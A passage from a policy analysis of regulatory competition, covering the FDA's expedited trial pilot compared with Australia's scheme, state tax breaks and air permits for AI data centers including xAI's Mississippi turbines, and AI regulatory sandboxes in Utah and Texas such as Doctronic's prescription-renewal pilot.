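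The center's other, more serious objection is that QRIs could have conflicts of interest. The FDA expects companies to pay QRIs directly after the pilot, and it will not set the fees. An institution that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a worrying result in animals or to accept a risky dose. The same institution might also run the ethics committee and the hospital where the trial takes place, and so earn money only if the trial goes ahead. The center wants the FDA to bar the same staff from advising a company and reviewing the ethics of its trial, and to require QRIs to send it their unedited assessments. The MRCT Center, a research center that supports the pilot's aim, also warned of conflicts of interest in its *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026).

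Drug companies mainly feared that the pilot would slow them down. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, said that the FDA might have to review both the QRI's work and the underlying data (Eglovitch 2026, *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot*). The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine worried that large companies with existing ties to research institutions would benefit most. IFP shares the concern about extra review. It wants Congress to let the FDA rely on a QRI's judgment that a trial may proceed, and to exempt early trials from the statutory manufacturing standard.

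These two sets of complaints are in tension. The more the FDA trusts a QRI's work instead of repeating it, the more time the company saves, but the more the QRI's conflict of interest matters.

The FDA (2026) announced the final design, which includes conflict-of-interest requirements, on September 15 and took applications until October 30. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026), the agency intends to notify the successful applicants by December 18. BioCentury expected the first trial applications under the pilot in 2027, so no one will know before then whether it saves time or brings trials back.

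### Eighteen thousand trials

The case for copying Australia depends on the claim that it is faster and no less safe. To support the safety claim, IFP cites over 18,000 Australian trials since 2006 and reports "no evidence of differences" in safety.

The number probably comes from the national trial registry, ANZCTR, which counted 18,453 Australian trials registered from 2006 to 2020. That total is less relevant than it seems because it covers far more than Phase 1. It also includes trials that never went through the notification scheme, because the TGA's handbook limits the scheme to trials of unapproved products. For comparison, Australia had only 493 registered Phase 1 cancer trials in the decade to 2022.

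Suppose that 1 Phase 1 trial in 1,000 ends in disaster under American rules and 2 in 1,000 under lighter ones. Over 18,000 trials, the lighter rules would lead to about 36 disasters instead of 18, and anyone who counted carefully would probably notice the difference. Over 500 trials, they would lead to an average of 1 disaster instead of 0.5, and the chance of having none would be 37 percent under the lighter rules and 61 percent under the American ones. A clean record over 500 trials would therefore be weak evidence that the lighter rules were as safe as the American ones.

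The absence of evidence also means little unless someone has looked for it, and IFP does not give injury rates for either country. A proper comparison would need similar drugs at similar doses, because companies choose which drugs they test in Australia. Equal injury rates could conceal weaker protection there if companies mostly send familiar kinds of drugs, but would count in Australia's favor if they send the more experimental ones.

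Australia's ethics committees have reviewed early trials for decades, under a regulator that can inspect the sites, and the country has kept the scheme. A very large difference in safety would probably have come to light by now. This record makes it unlikely that the Australian system is reckless, but it does not rule out a moderately higher risk to volunteers.

### Telling burden from protection

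One test of whether Operation TrialBlazer is part of a race to the bottom is whether the United States would want each change in the program even if no trial had ever moved abroad.

A single ethics review is easy to justify, because volunteers gain little when dozens of hospitals examine the same plan, and federal policy already requires a single review for most federally funded research. Clearer guidance on storage data is also justified, because the FDA had never formally asked for the extra months of data. Competition seems to have helped here by making officials examine delays that had not affected them.

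Manufacturing standards are harder to judge. Most of the clinical holds in 2013 involved deficiencies in manufacturing data, which is also where Australia saves the most time. The FDA may have been protecting volunteers from badly made drugs, or it may have been stopping trials over missing paperwork. Researchers with access to the files could check which deficiencies could have injured someone, and whether an Australian ethics committee would have caught them with the shorter documents it receives. If most were harmless, the American requirements are largely a burden, but if many were dangerous, an exemption like Australia's would remove protection.

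Strict American rules also protect only the people in trials that stay in the United States. Mikhail argues similarly that the FDA is less able to oversee safety when trials move overseas. A somewhat lighter American process could therefore make volunteers safer overall if it brought back trials from places with poor supervision. The argument is weaker for trials that would otherwise run in Australia, where a capable regulator and experienced committees already oversee them.

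So far, there is little sign that governments are repeatedly loosening safeguards to compete with each other. Australia's lighter process is decades old, so it did not begin as a response to recent American changes. The people most at risk are volunteers in the host country, which by Revesz's argument gives both governments a reason to be careful. The United States has kept the FDA's power to stop any trial. Protection would most likely weaken through a later decision to let paid advisers replace the FDA's own review, and that decision is more likely if the pilot looks like a success.

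Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* lists the outcomes the FDA plans to assess in its pilot: better applications, fewer holds and requests for information, earlier discovery of problems, and faster starts. None of these directly measures harm to trial volunteers, and a fall in the number of holds could mean either that applications had improved or that reviewers had become less careful. The National Center for Health Research asked the FDA to publish serious side effects and any major deficiencies that QRIs missed, which would help show which explanation was right. The FDA chooses the pilot's companies from those that volunteer, so they may be better prepared than average. To learn whether the new process is faster and equally safe, the agency would have to compare them with similar companies that used the ordinary one.

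## Data centers, tax exemptions and local permits

Companies train AI models and run them for customers in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. An AI company choosing a site wants low costs and an early start, like a biotechnology company choosing a country for its first trial. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) counted more than 4,000 data centers in the United States and described the competition for them among state and local governments as fierce.

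### How a site search works

The most common offer is an exemption from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. Some places offer property tax abatements or tax credits instead (Fortune, 2026). Local governments may add cheap land, and officials may promise quick environmental permits. A fast connection to the electricity grid can be worth more than any of these, because one data center can use as much power as a mid-sized city and may wait years to be connected.

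A developer usually considers sites in several states and asks officials at each site for an offer. It often works through a consultant or a shell company with a code name, and asks officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Residents may then learn who is coming only when the land needs rezoning. The agreements also help the developer bargain, since it sees every bid while each county sees only its own. In Tiebout's model, competition between towns works well only if everyone knows what each town offers.

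### Exemptions that outgrew their forecasts

By spring 2026, 38 states had tax incentives specifically for data centers. Much of what is known about their cost comes from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and wants to end those for data centers. Its 2025 report, *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska), describes how rapid growth caused costs to exceed the states' own estimates. Later cost figures have been even higher.

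| State | Earlier estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | about $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion for the same year |
| Texas | $130 million for 2025 | more than $1 billion |
| Virginia | about $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |

The figures for Georgia come from Good Jobs First's newest report, as summarized by AutoInformed; those for Texas come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and those for Virginia from Bloomberg Government. The forecasts were wrong partly because the exemptions generally have no cap. When companies began filling data centers with expensive AI chips, the cost to the state rose with every purchase, without legislators having to vote for the increase.

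Fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to *Several States Didn't Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (Hardy, 2026). Virginia publishes its total loss but does not name the companies that benefit.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling the exemptions subsidies because it regards them as the ordinary tax treatment of business equipment. Many economists agree that a sales tax should fall on consumers, since companies pass a tax on equipment into their prices and customers then pay sales tax on that added amount. This is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for exempting only data centers above a certain size. The revenue figures can also overstate the loss, because a state loses nothing by exempting a data center that would otherwise have gone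 elsewhere.

### What Virginia's exemption bought

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers and has given their equipment a tax exemption since 2010. In 2019 the state legislature's audit office, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that 90 percent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to Virginia without the exemption.

The 90 percent figure is a judgment about how companies choose sites, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Virginia without the exemption. JLARC returned to the subject in 2024 with a year-long study that included more than 300 interviews, described in the Fredericksburg Free Press' *JLARC data center report examines energy impact, sales tax exemption* (2024). According to News-Press NOW, the industry representatives unanimously said that ending the exemption would make Virginia less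 competitive. They know their own business, but they also have a financial interest in keeping the exemption. Northern Virginia had other attractions, including dense fiber-optic networks and many existing data centers to connect to.

Even a correct estimate would apply only to Virginia. If most other states offer similar exemptions, a company might leave Virginia for Ohio over a 6 percent tax. But if every state dropped its exemption, the company would still need a data center and would probably build it somewhere in the country. An exemption can therefore determine whether a particular state gets a data center, even if all the exemptions together bring almost no additional data centers to the country. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the states are giving up revenue rather than safety.

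Whether Virginia made a good deal depends on the measure. Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia policy blog, quotes an older JLARC evaluation that found the exemption much more expensive per job than most incentives, and concludes that the exemption does not pay for itself. Cardinal News (2026), using JLARC's later reports, ranks it second among the state's incentives by labor income generated per dollar. Much of that income goes to construction workers. JLARC found that a typical site employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once the building is running.

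To qualify for Virginia's exemption, a company generally has to create 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Suppose a data center in Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6 percent, buys $1 billion of equipment and employs 50 people. The exemption saves the company $60 million, or $1.2 million per permanent job. If 90 percent of such investment depended on the exemption, each job it attracted would cost Virginia about $1.33 million. If only half did, each would cost $2.4 million. The company will claim the exemption again when it replaces its servers after several years.

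Local governments often do much better than this suggests, because they collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. JLARC's older evaluation reported more than $154 million in such revenue for Loudoun County, the center of the industry. According to Virginia Business, the head of Virginia's economic development agency defended the rising cost by telling JLARC that it grew in proportion to capital investment.

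### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

While tax exemptions cost the public money, lenient environmental permits can affect people's health. The best-known permit dispute involves xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. In 2024, xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus to train its chatbot, Grok. The site did not yet have enough grid power. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI ran portable gas turbines while it waited for a 150-megawatt substation, relying on a county exemption for generators that stay in place for less than 364 days.

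The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, accepted the exemption, although environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, protested for months. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

In the same month, an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away, to power a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights group, later sued, and its *Complaint* (2026) reprints the correspondence with Mississippi's environmental regulator. An xAI executive wrote to the regulator about the plan on July 25 and received an answer four days later. The site had three turbines by August 1. It had 18 by the end of October, 27 by early January and 69 by October 2026, according to Lin (2026), in *Judge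 denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

xAI may have crossed the state line to avoid another fight over permits, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. On paper, the two regulators' positions were similar, since both exempted equipment that would stay for less than a year. The Southaven land was also close to Colossus 2 and had previously held a power plant. The clearer difference was political. After a year of protests, officials in Memphis had reason to look harder at another row of turbines, while Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the company and cited about $20 billion of investment in the state, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported.

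The site's power plant also sends pollution across the state border. Mississippi gained the investment, but people in Memphis breathe some of the exhaust. Even Revesz accepted federal action for this kind of spillover.

### Is a turbine on a trailer mobile?

The federal Clean Air Act already sets minimum requirements that states cannot lower to attract a factory. A company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant. To get one, it must use the best available pollution controls, show through modeling that the air will still meet federal standards, and let the public comment. States issue most of these permits under plans approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

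Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources." The state regulator reasoned that the Southaven turbines qualified because they sat on trailers, and that they were temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP replied that the plan has no exemption for temporary equipment, and that mobile sources are those such as cars and trains, which pollute while they move. Federal standards define a turbine as stationary, even if it is mounted on a vehicle, unless it moves or is meant to move while operating. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, each of the Southaven turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. They stand on concrete pads and are connected to gas and power lines.

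The label "temporary" also became harder to defend in 2026, when the regulator let xAI keep some of the temporary turbines running for another five months because the permanent ones, which have permits, were late.

### What is known about the air

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the permit threshold, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. By October, its lawyers at Earthjustice put the nitrogen oxide figure for the larger plant at more than 5,000 tons in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). These estimates are of potential emissions, which are the legal test for needing a permit. Actual emissions depend on how often xAI runs the turbines and how well the controls work.

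xAI's consultants told the regulator that the smaller turbines had catalytic systems to remove nitrogen oxides and that the larger ones used water injection, a simpler control. The regulator maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules. The NAACP does not dispute that some have catalytic systems, but it says that only 14 of the first 27 did. Gizmodo reported in 2026, when there were 46 turbines, that nobody was monitoring their pollution.

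Measurements of air quality around the first data center are mixed. In June 2025 the city of Memphis paid for air tests at three places and reported no dangerous levels, but the tests did not include ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and covered too little time to rule out harm. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79 percent since xAI arrived. Peaks depend heavily on weather, so this is weaker evidence than a similar rise in the average would be.

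Ozone already exceeded the federal standard in both counties, and the number of high-ozone days in the Mississippi county had been rising since 2019, years before the turbines arrived, so these figures don't show that xAI caused the smog. The existing pollution does make the missing permit more serious, because the review would have had to consider whether the area's air could absorb more. Neighbors also complained about constant noise and filed a separate class action, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

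### The courts and the federal government

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators do not act, and the NAACP did so in April 2026. In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and then to dismiss the suit. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, and that private plaintiffs cannot continue over its objection. The department attached a statement from a Pentagon official that the military relied on Grok, which had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran.

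On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but refused to let it end the case, finding nothing in the Act that allowed it to end a citizen's suit on its own. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government did have that power. On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not order xAI to turn anything off.

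The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or 0.2 percent of the investment the governor cited. Several violations would cost more, but a company racing to train a model might still pay the fines to start early. An order to shut down would be a much stronger deterrent.

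The EPA could still change the rule that xAI is accused of breaking. In a January 2026 rule, the agency stated that a turbine on a trailer can count as stationary and set a 24-month limit for treating one as temporary under its emission standards (EPA, 2026). But the same rule would exclude portable turbines if the agency later adopted separate standards for them as mobile equipment. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that the EPA's air chief confirmed in March that the agency was considering such a policy. By September, an environmental lawyer was describing a hasty effort to write such a rule, according to *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026).

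Harder lists three other changes that ease environmental rules for AI infrastructure. The EPA proposed letting companies do more construction before getting a permit, and issued guidance that off-grid power plants are generally exempt from its acid rain program. It also proposed ending federal requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources. States would then decide whether residents can participate, which would give states another incentive to offer developers.

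As a result, the threshold between small and large pollution sources matters more. In Texas, one data center power project has a permit to emit 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where stricter rules begin at 50. Environmental groups accuse companies there of splitting or limiting projects to stay below the threshold.

The EPA says it is speeding up permits without weakening protection. The White House defends its policy as a way to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. A federal minimum standard can stop states from undercutting each other, but the federal government is itself competing with China, which gives it a reason to lower that standard.

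### States and towns push back

Many states have meanwhile become less generous. By March 2026, more than a dozen were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Minnesota repealed its exemption for electricity but extended the one for equipment. Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on new exemptions. Virginia's regular legislative session ended without a budget because lawmakers could not agree whether to keep the state's exemption. They eventually kept it but added a statewide tax on the electricity that large data centers use, according to The Commonwealth Institute, which favored repeal. A subcommittee is due to make recommendations before the 2027 session.

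Some local governments stopped accepting projects. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers in August 2025 after residents fought a proposal whose eventual user had not been named. Several counties in Georgia also paused applications. A Gallup poll published in May 2026 found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area.

Electricity regulators have focused on who pays for new power lines and plants. If a utility builds them for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centers above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for large customers of Dominion Energy that November, with 14-year contracts beginning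 in 2027. Such contracts discourage companies from reserving power in several states while they decide where to build, and also make it costly to leave.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. Voters had begun to see the costs of hosting in their electricity bills and state budgets, and demand for sites was so strong that a government could ask for more without expecting every developer to leave.

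Singapore went through a similar change earlier. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for power and land. Much of the growth moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, so Singapore lost investment because of the pause. But when it reopened applications in 2022, it could be selective. It invited companies to compete on energy efficiency and economic value, and in 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 megawatts from more than 20 applications. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. Johor also began turning some projects away.

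### Where the computers are and which law governs the model

None of these contests was about the safety of the AI models themselves. A sales-tax exemption makes training a model cheaper, and an air permit limits pollution from the turbines that power the training, but neither determines whether the developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

xAI shows how far apart the locations can be. When the NAACP sued, the company was incorporated in Nevada and had its main office in California. The subsidiary that owns the turbines was a Wyoming company based in Texas. The computers were in Tennessee and the turbines in Mississippi, while Grok's users were all over the world. Mississippi's air rules apply because the turbines are there, but they have no bearing on what Grok may tell a user in Paris.

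A law about AI models can apply based on where the developer trains a model, where the developer does business, or where people use the model. Only the first kind, a place-of-activity rule, depends on where the computers are, so developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. If Tennessee required a safety review of every model trained there, xAI could train its next model in another state and still offer it to customers in Memphis. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers developers based largely on their revenue and the computing power they use for training, wherever the computers are. The EU's AI Act also applies wherever the computers are, but European copyright law may depend on their location.

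A government still has some power over a model that runs on its territory, because it can inspect the data center, cut off its electricity or seize the machines. The United States also uses export controls to influence which countries get advanced chips. The Southaven case could have a similar effect to cutting off electricity. The plaintiffs want cleaner air, but the Pentagon told the court that losing the turbines could prevent it from using and upgrading Grok.

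Hosting an AI company may also make officials less willing to regulate it. Mississippi's governor asked a federal court to protect xAI from a pollution suit by some of his constituents. A state that depends on an AI company for investment and tax revenue might likewise oppose safety rules for the company's models, even if those rules would apply wherever the company put its computers.

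## AI sandboxes in Utah, Texas and the European Union

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a government waives or relaxes specific rules for a limited trial under agreed supervision. An AI company needs this kind of help when its product would break an existing rule, while a data center developer asks a state for tax breaks, power and a quick permit.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modeled it on clinical trials of drugs. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016 for companies whose products did not fit rules written for banks. By 2024, 19 of the 27 EU countries had sandboxes for finance. Some studies find that venture investment rises after a sandbox opens, but governments report mixed effects on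 competition, and little research has tested whether sandboxes work. A regulator that runs a sandbox also helps companies enter the market, which can conflict with protecting the public from them.

### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's commerce department. The office can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies in any industry. Its first, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period in which the company could correct the app if it held conversations that only a licensed therapist may have. A second agreement let Dentacor help diagnose certain dental conditions.

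The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how a company can get a state rule waived. The company tells the office what its product does and which rule stands in the way. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical licensing board review the proposal, and most applicants revise it several times. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the waiver agreement, so the AI office cannot waive another agency's rules alone.

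The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the terms of one waiver, for a company whose software renews prescriptions. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce Utah's law against practicing medicine without a license against Doctronic for authorizing renewals. It also promised not to discipline the physicians whose names appear on the renewals, as long as they rely on the software and do not deal with the patient directly. The office's published answers now describe the licensing standards for such professionals as "untouched," which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

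In return, Doctronic must follow its safety plan, tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and any harm it learns of. The agreement lasts 12 months. Under current law, the office may extend an agreement twice, for up to three years in total. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

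The waiver covers only enforcement by the state, so an injured patient can still sue. When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service weakened that right by disclaiming liability for malpractice and capping damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, four months after launch, the office proposed removing both provisions for AI renewals. The office now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Courts have yet to decide how far a company is responsible for its AI's medical mistakes, as Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

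Utah also cannot waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's pilots therefore depend on federal regulators choosing not to intervene, much as Montana's clinics for experimental treatments do.

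### Renewing old prescriptions and writing new ones

Doctronic's prescription renewal service launched in January 2026 with about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

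Oversight loosens in three phases. A physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every renewal after the software issued it. After that, they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Legion Health and August AI have since started similar pilots. Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further because its AI can diagnose a condition and start treatment. The AI may treat only mild acne, using a short list of drugs applied to the skin. Prices start at $4.99 a month. As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, this pilot also has three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.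 Another company, Expect Fitness, may assess patients and assign physical therapy exercises.

The program is popular with companies. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah asks for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

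### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that each refill requires a clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing a prescription without one may stay on the wrong dose or an outdated drug for years.

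The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The board only advises the state, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

The American College of Physicians, which represents doctors of internal medicine, took a narrower position. Its president and its Utah governor, Carney and Tipton, urged the board to oppose renewals without a physician until independent evidence showed that such renewals were safe and effective. This objection is harder to answer than the board's because the College accepts the first phase and asks what would justify the later ones. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also disputed that renewing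 a prescription is a low-risk administrative task.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tightened the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and adding screening questions before each refill of a blood thinner. The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or offer a free telehealth appointment. It chose instead to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients declined, because many of the people the pilot might help have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults don't have one.

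One of the office's reasons for this choice is weak. The office argues in its memorandum that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, but the list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. In the same memorandum, the office explains that kidney tests matter for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests for some patients. The better argument is that ordinary practice is no stricter. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency 30-day refill from their own records.

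### What the first five months measured

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

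The 91 percent is lower than the state's earlier figure. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the commerce department had cited Doctronic data showing a match with doctors in more than 99 percent of cases. That number probably comes from a Doctronic study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the treatment plans matched 99.2 percent of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test prescription renewals.

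The state also published a more favorable figure for the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two accepted the AI's recommendation in 97 percent of cases. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. On these figures, out of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed about 6 that the first physician wanted more information about and about 2 that neither physician accepted.

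The state reports that doctors disagreed with the AI about as often as they disagree with each other, so it does not follow that 2 in 100 patients would have been hurt. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not know that it was missing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

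The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. That total includes people who forget their pills or dislike the side effects, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. It is unknown how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without their medicines.

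A more basic limitation is that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and a doctor had approved every prescription. The state had waived its licensing law so that software could authorize prescriptions without a doctor's approval, but the data covered only the less controversial use of AI to prepare refills for doctors.

### What 500 cases can show

If Nolla's reviewers find no serious error in the first 500 patients, the result would rule out only true error rates above about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a rate of 0.6 percent, the chance of 500 clean cases in a row is (1 − 0.006)^500, or about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit.

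| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A rate of 0.6 percent might be tolerable for acne creams, where serious errors are hard to make and usually easy to undo, but it would be alarming for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a fatal hemorrhage.

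The original Doctronic threshold was even less informative than it appears in the table. 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, and most would be taking common, fairly safe medicines. The office later corrected much of this problem by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, so a good record with allergy pills no longer counts toward blood thinners. If the office used nine groups, one for each of the main classes on the drug list, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced.

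These calculations assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be about 1.2 percent even when they find no errors in 500 cases. Reviewers who check the file soon after a prescription also learn little about harm that appears weeks later.

Sampling in the last phase is even less likely to find rare errors. If 10 renewals in a month contain a serious error and physicians check 5 percent of all renewals at random, they have a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one. Checking 10 percent raises the chance to 65 percent.

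After a software update, a system's earlier record is only partial evidence of its safety. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found it overcautious. A version that approves more may make different mistakes. Mello warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of a similar "scope creep," in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without repeating the initial scrutiny. California requires robotaxi companies to modify their permits after certain changes, and a comparable rule in Utah would send a substantially changed version back to full review.

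### Do companies shop among states?

Doctronic chose Utah partly for its sandbox. Oskowitz called it the country's "most mature" and praised the state's officials as data-driven and collaborative. Pavelle said the company had also talked to regulators in Arizona, and named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programs.

However, Utah's waiver covers only Utah residents, so Doctronic still needs Nevada's permission to renew prescriptions there. In these pilots, the host's residents get both the service and the risk, unlike in Arizona's early car tests or Australia's drug trials. By Revesz's argument, this gives Utah a reason to be careful, and its officials did respond when local doctors complained. Utah also does not oppose AI rules in general, since its governor called in September 2026 for mandatory safety reports from AI developers.

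Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A company applies to the state's Department of Information Resources with a description of its system, an assessment of its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and a plan to limit harm. If the state approves the application, the company can test the system without a license or other authorization that state law would normally require. The attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a waived rule during the test. But Texas cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage suicide or violence.

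| | Utah | Texas | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | AI office, with the regulator of the field | Department of Information Resources | At least one authority in each country |
| Relief | Waiver of named state rules | Waiver of state rules, except the AI law's prohibitions | Advice, and no fines for those who follow it in good faith |
| Length | 12 months, with up to two extensions | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | Set in each participant's plan |
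| Reports | Monthly for Doctronic | Quarterly | Report at the end |

Utah and Texas can each give a company three years in its AI sandbox, but Utah must decide each year whether to continue. Utah's agreements also specify how many cases a physician must check, while the Texas statute leaves such details to the program.

The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with active sandboxes. An active sandbox may have no participants, so the list is weak evidence of competition. The Texas department must report the number of participating companies to the legislature each year, which will be a better measure of whether its sandbox attracts them.

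### Twenty-seven European sandboxes

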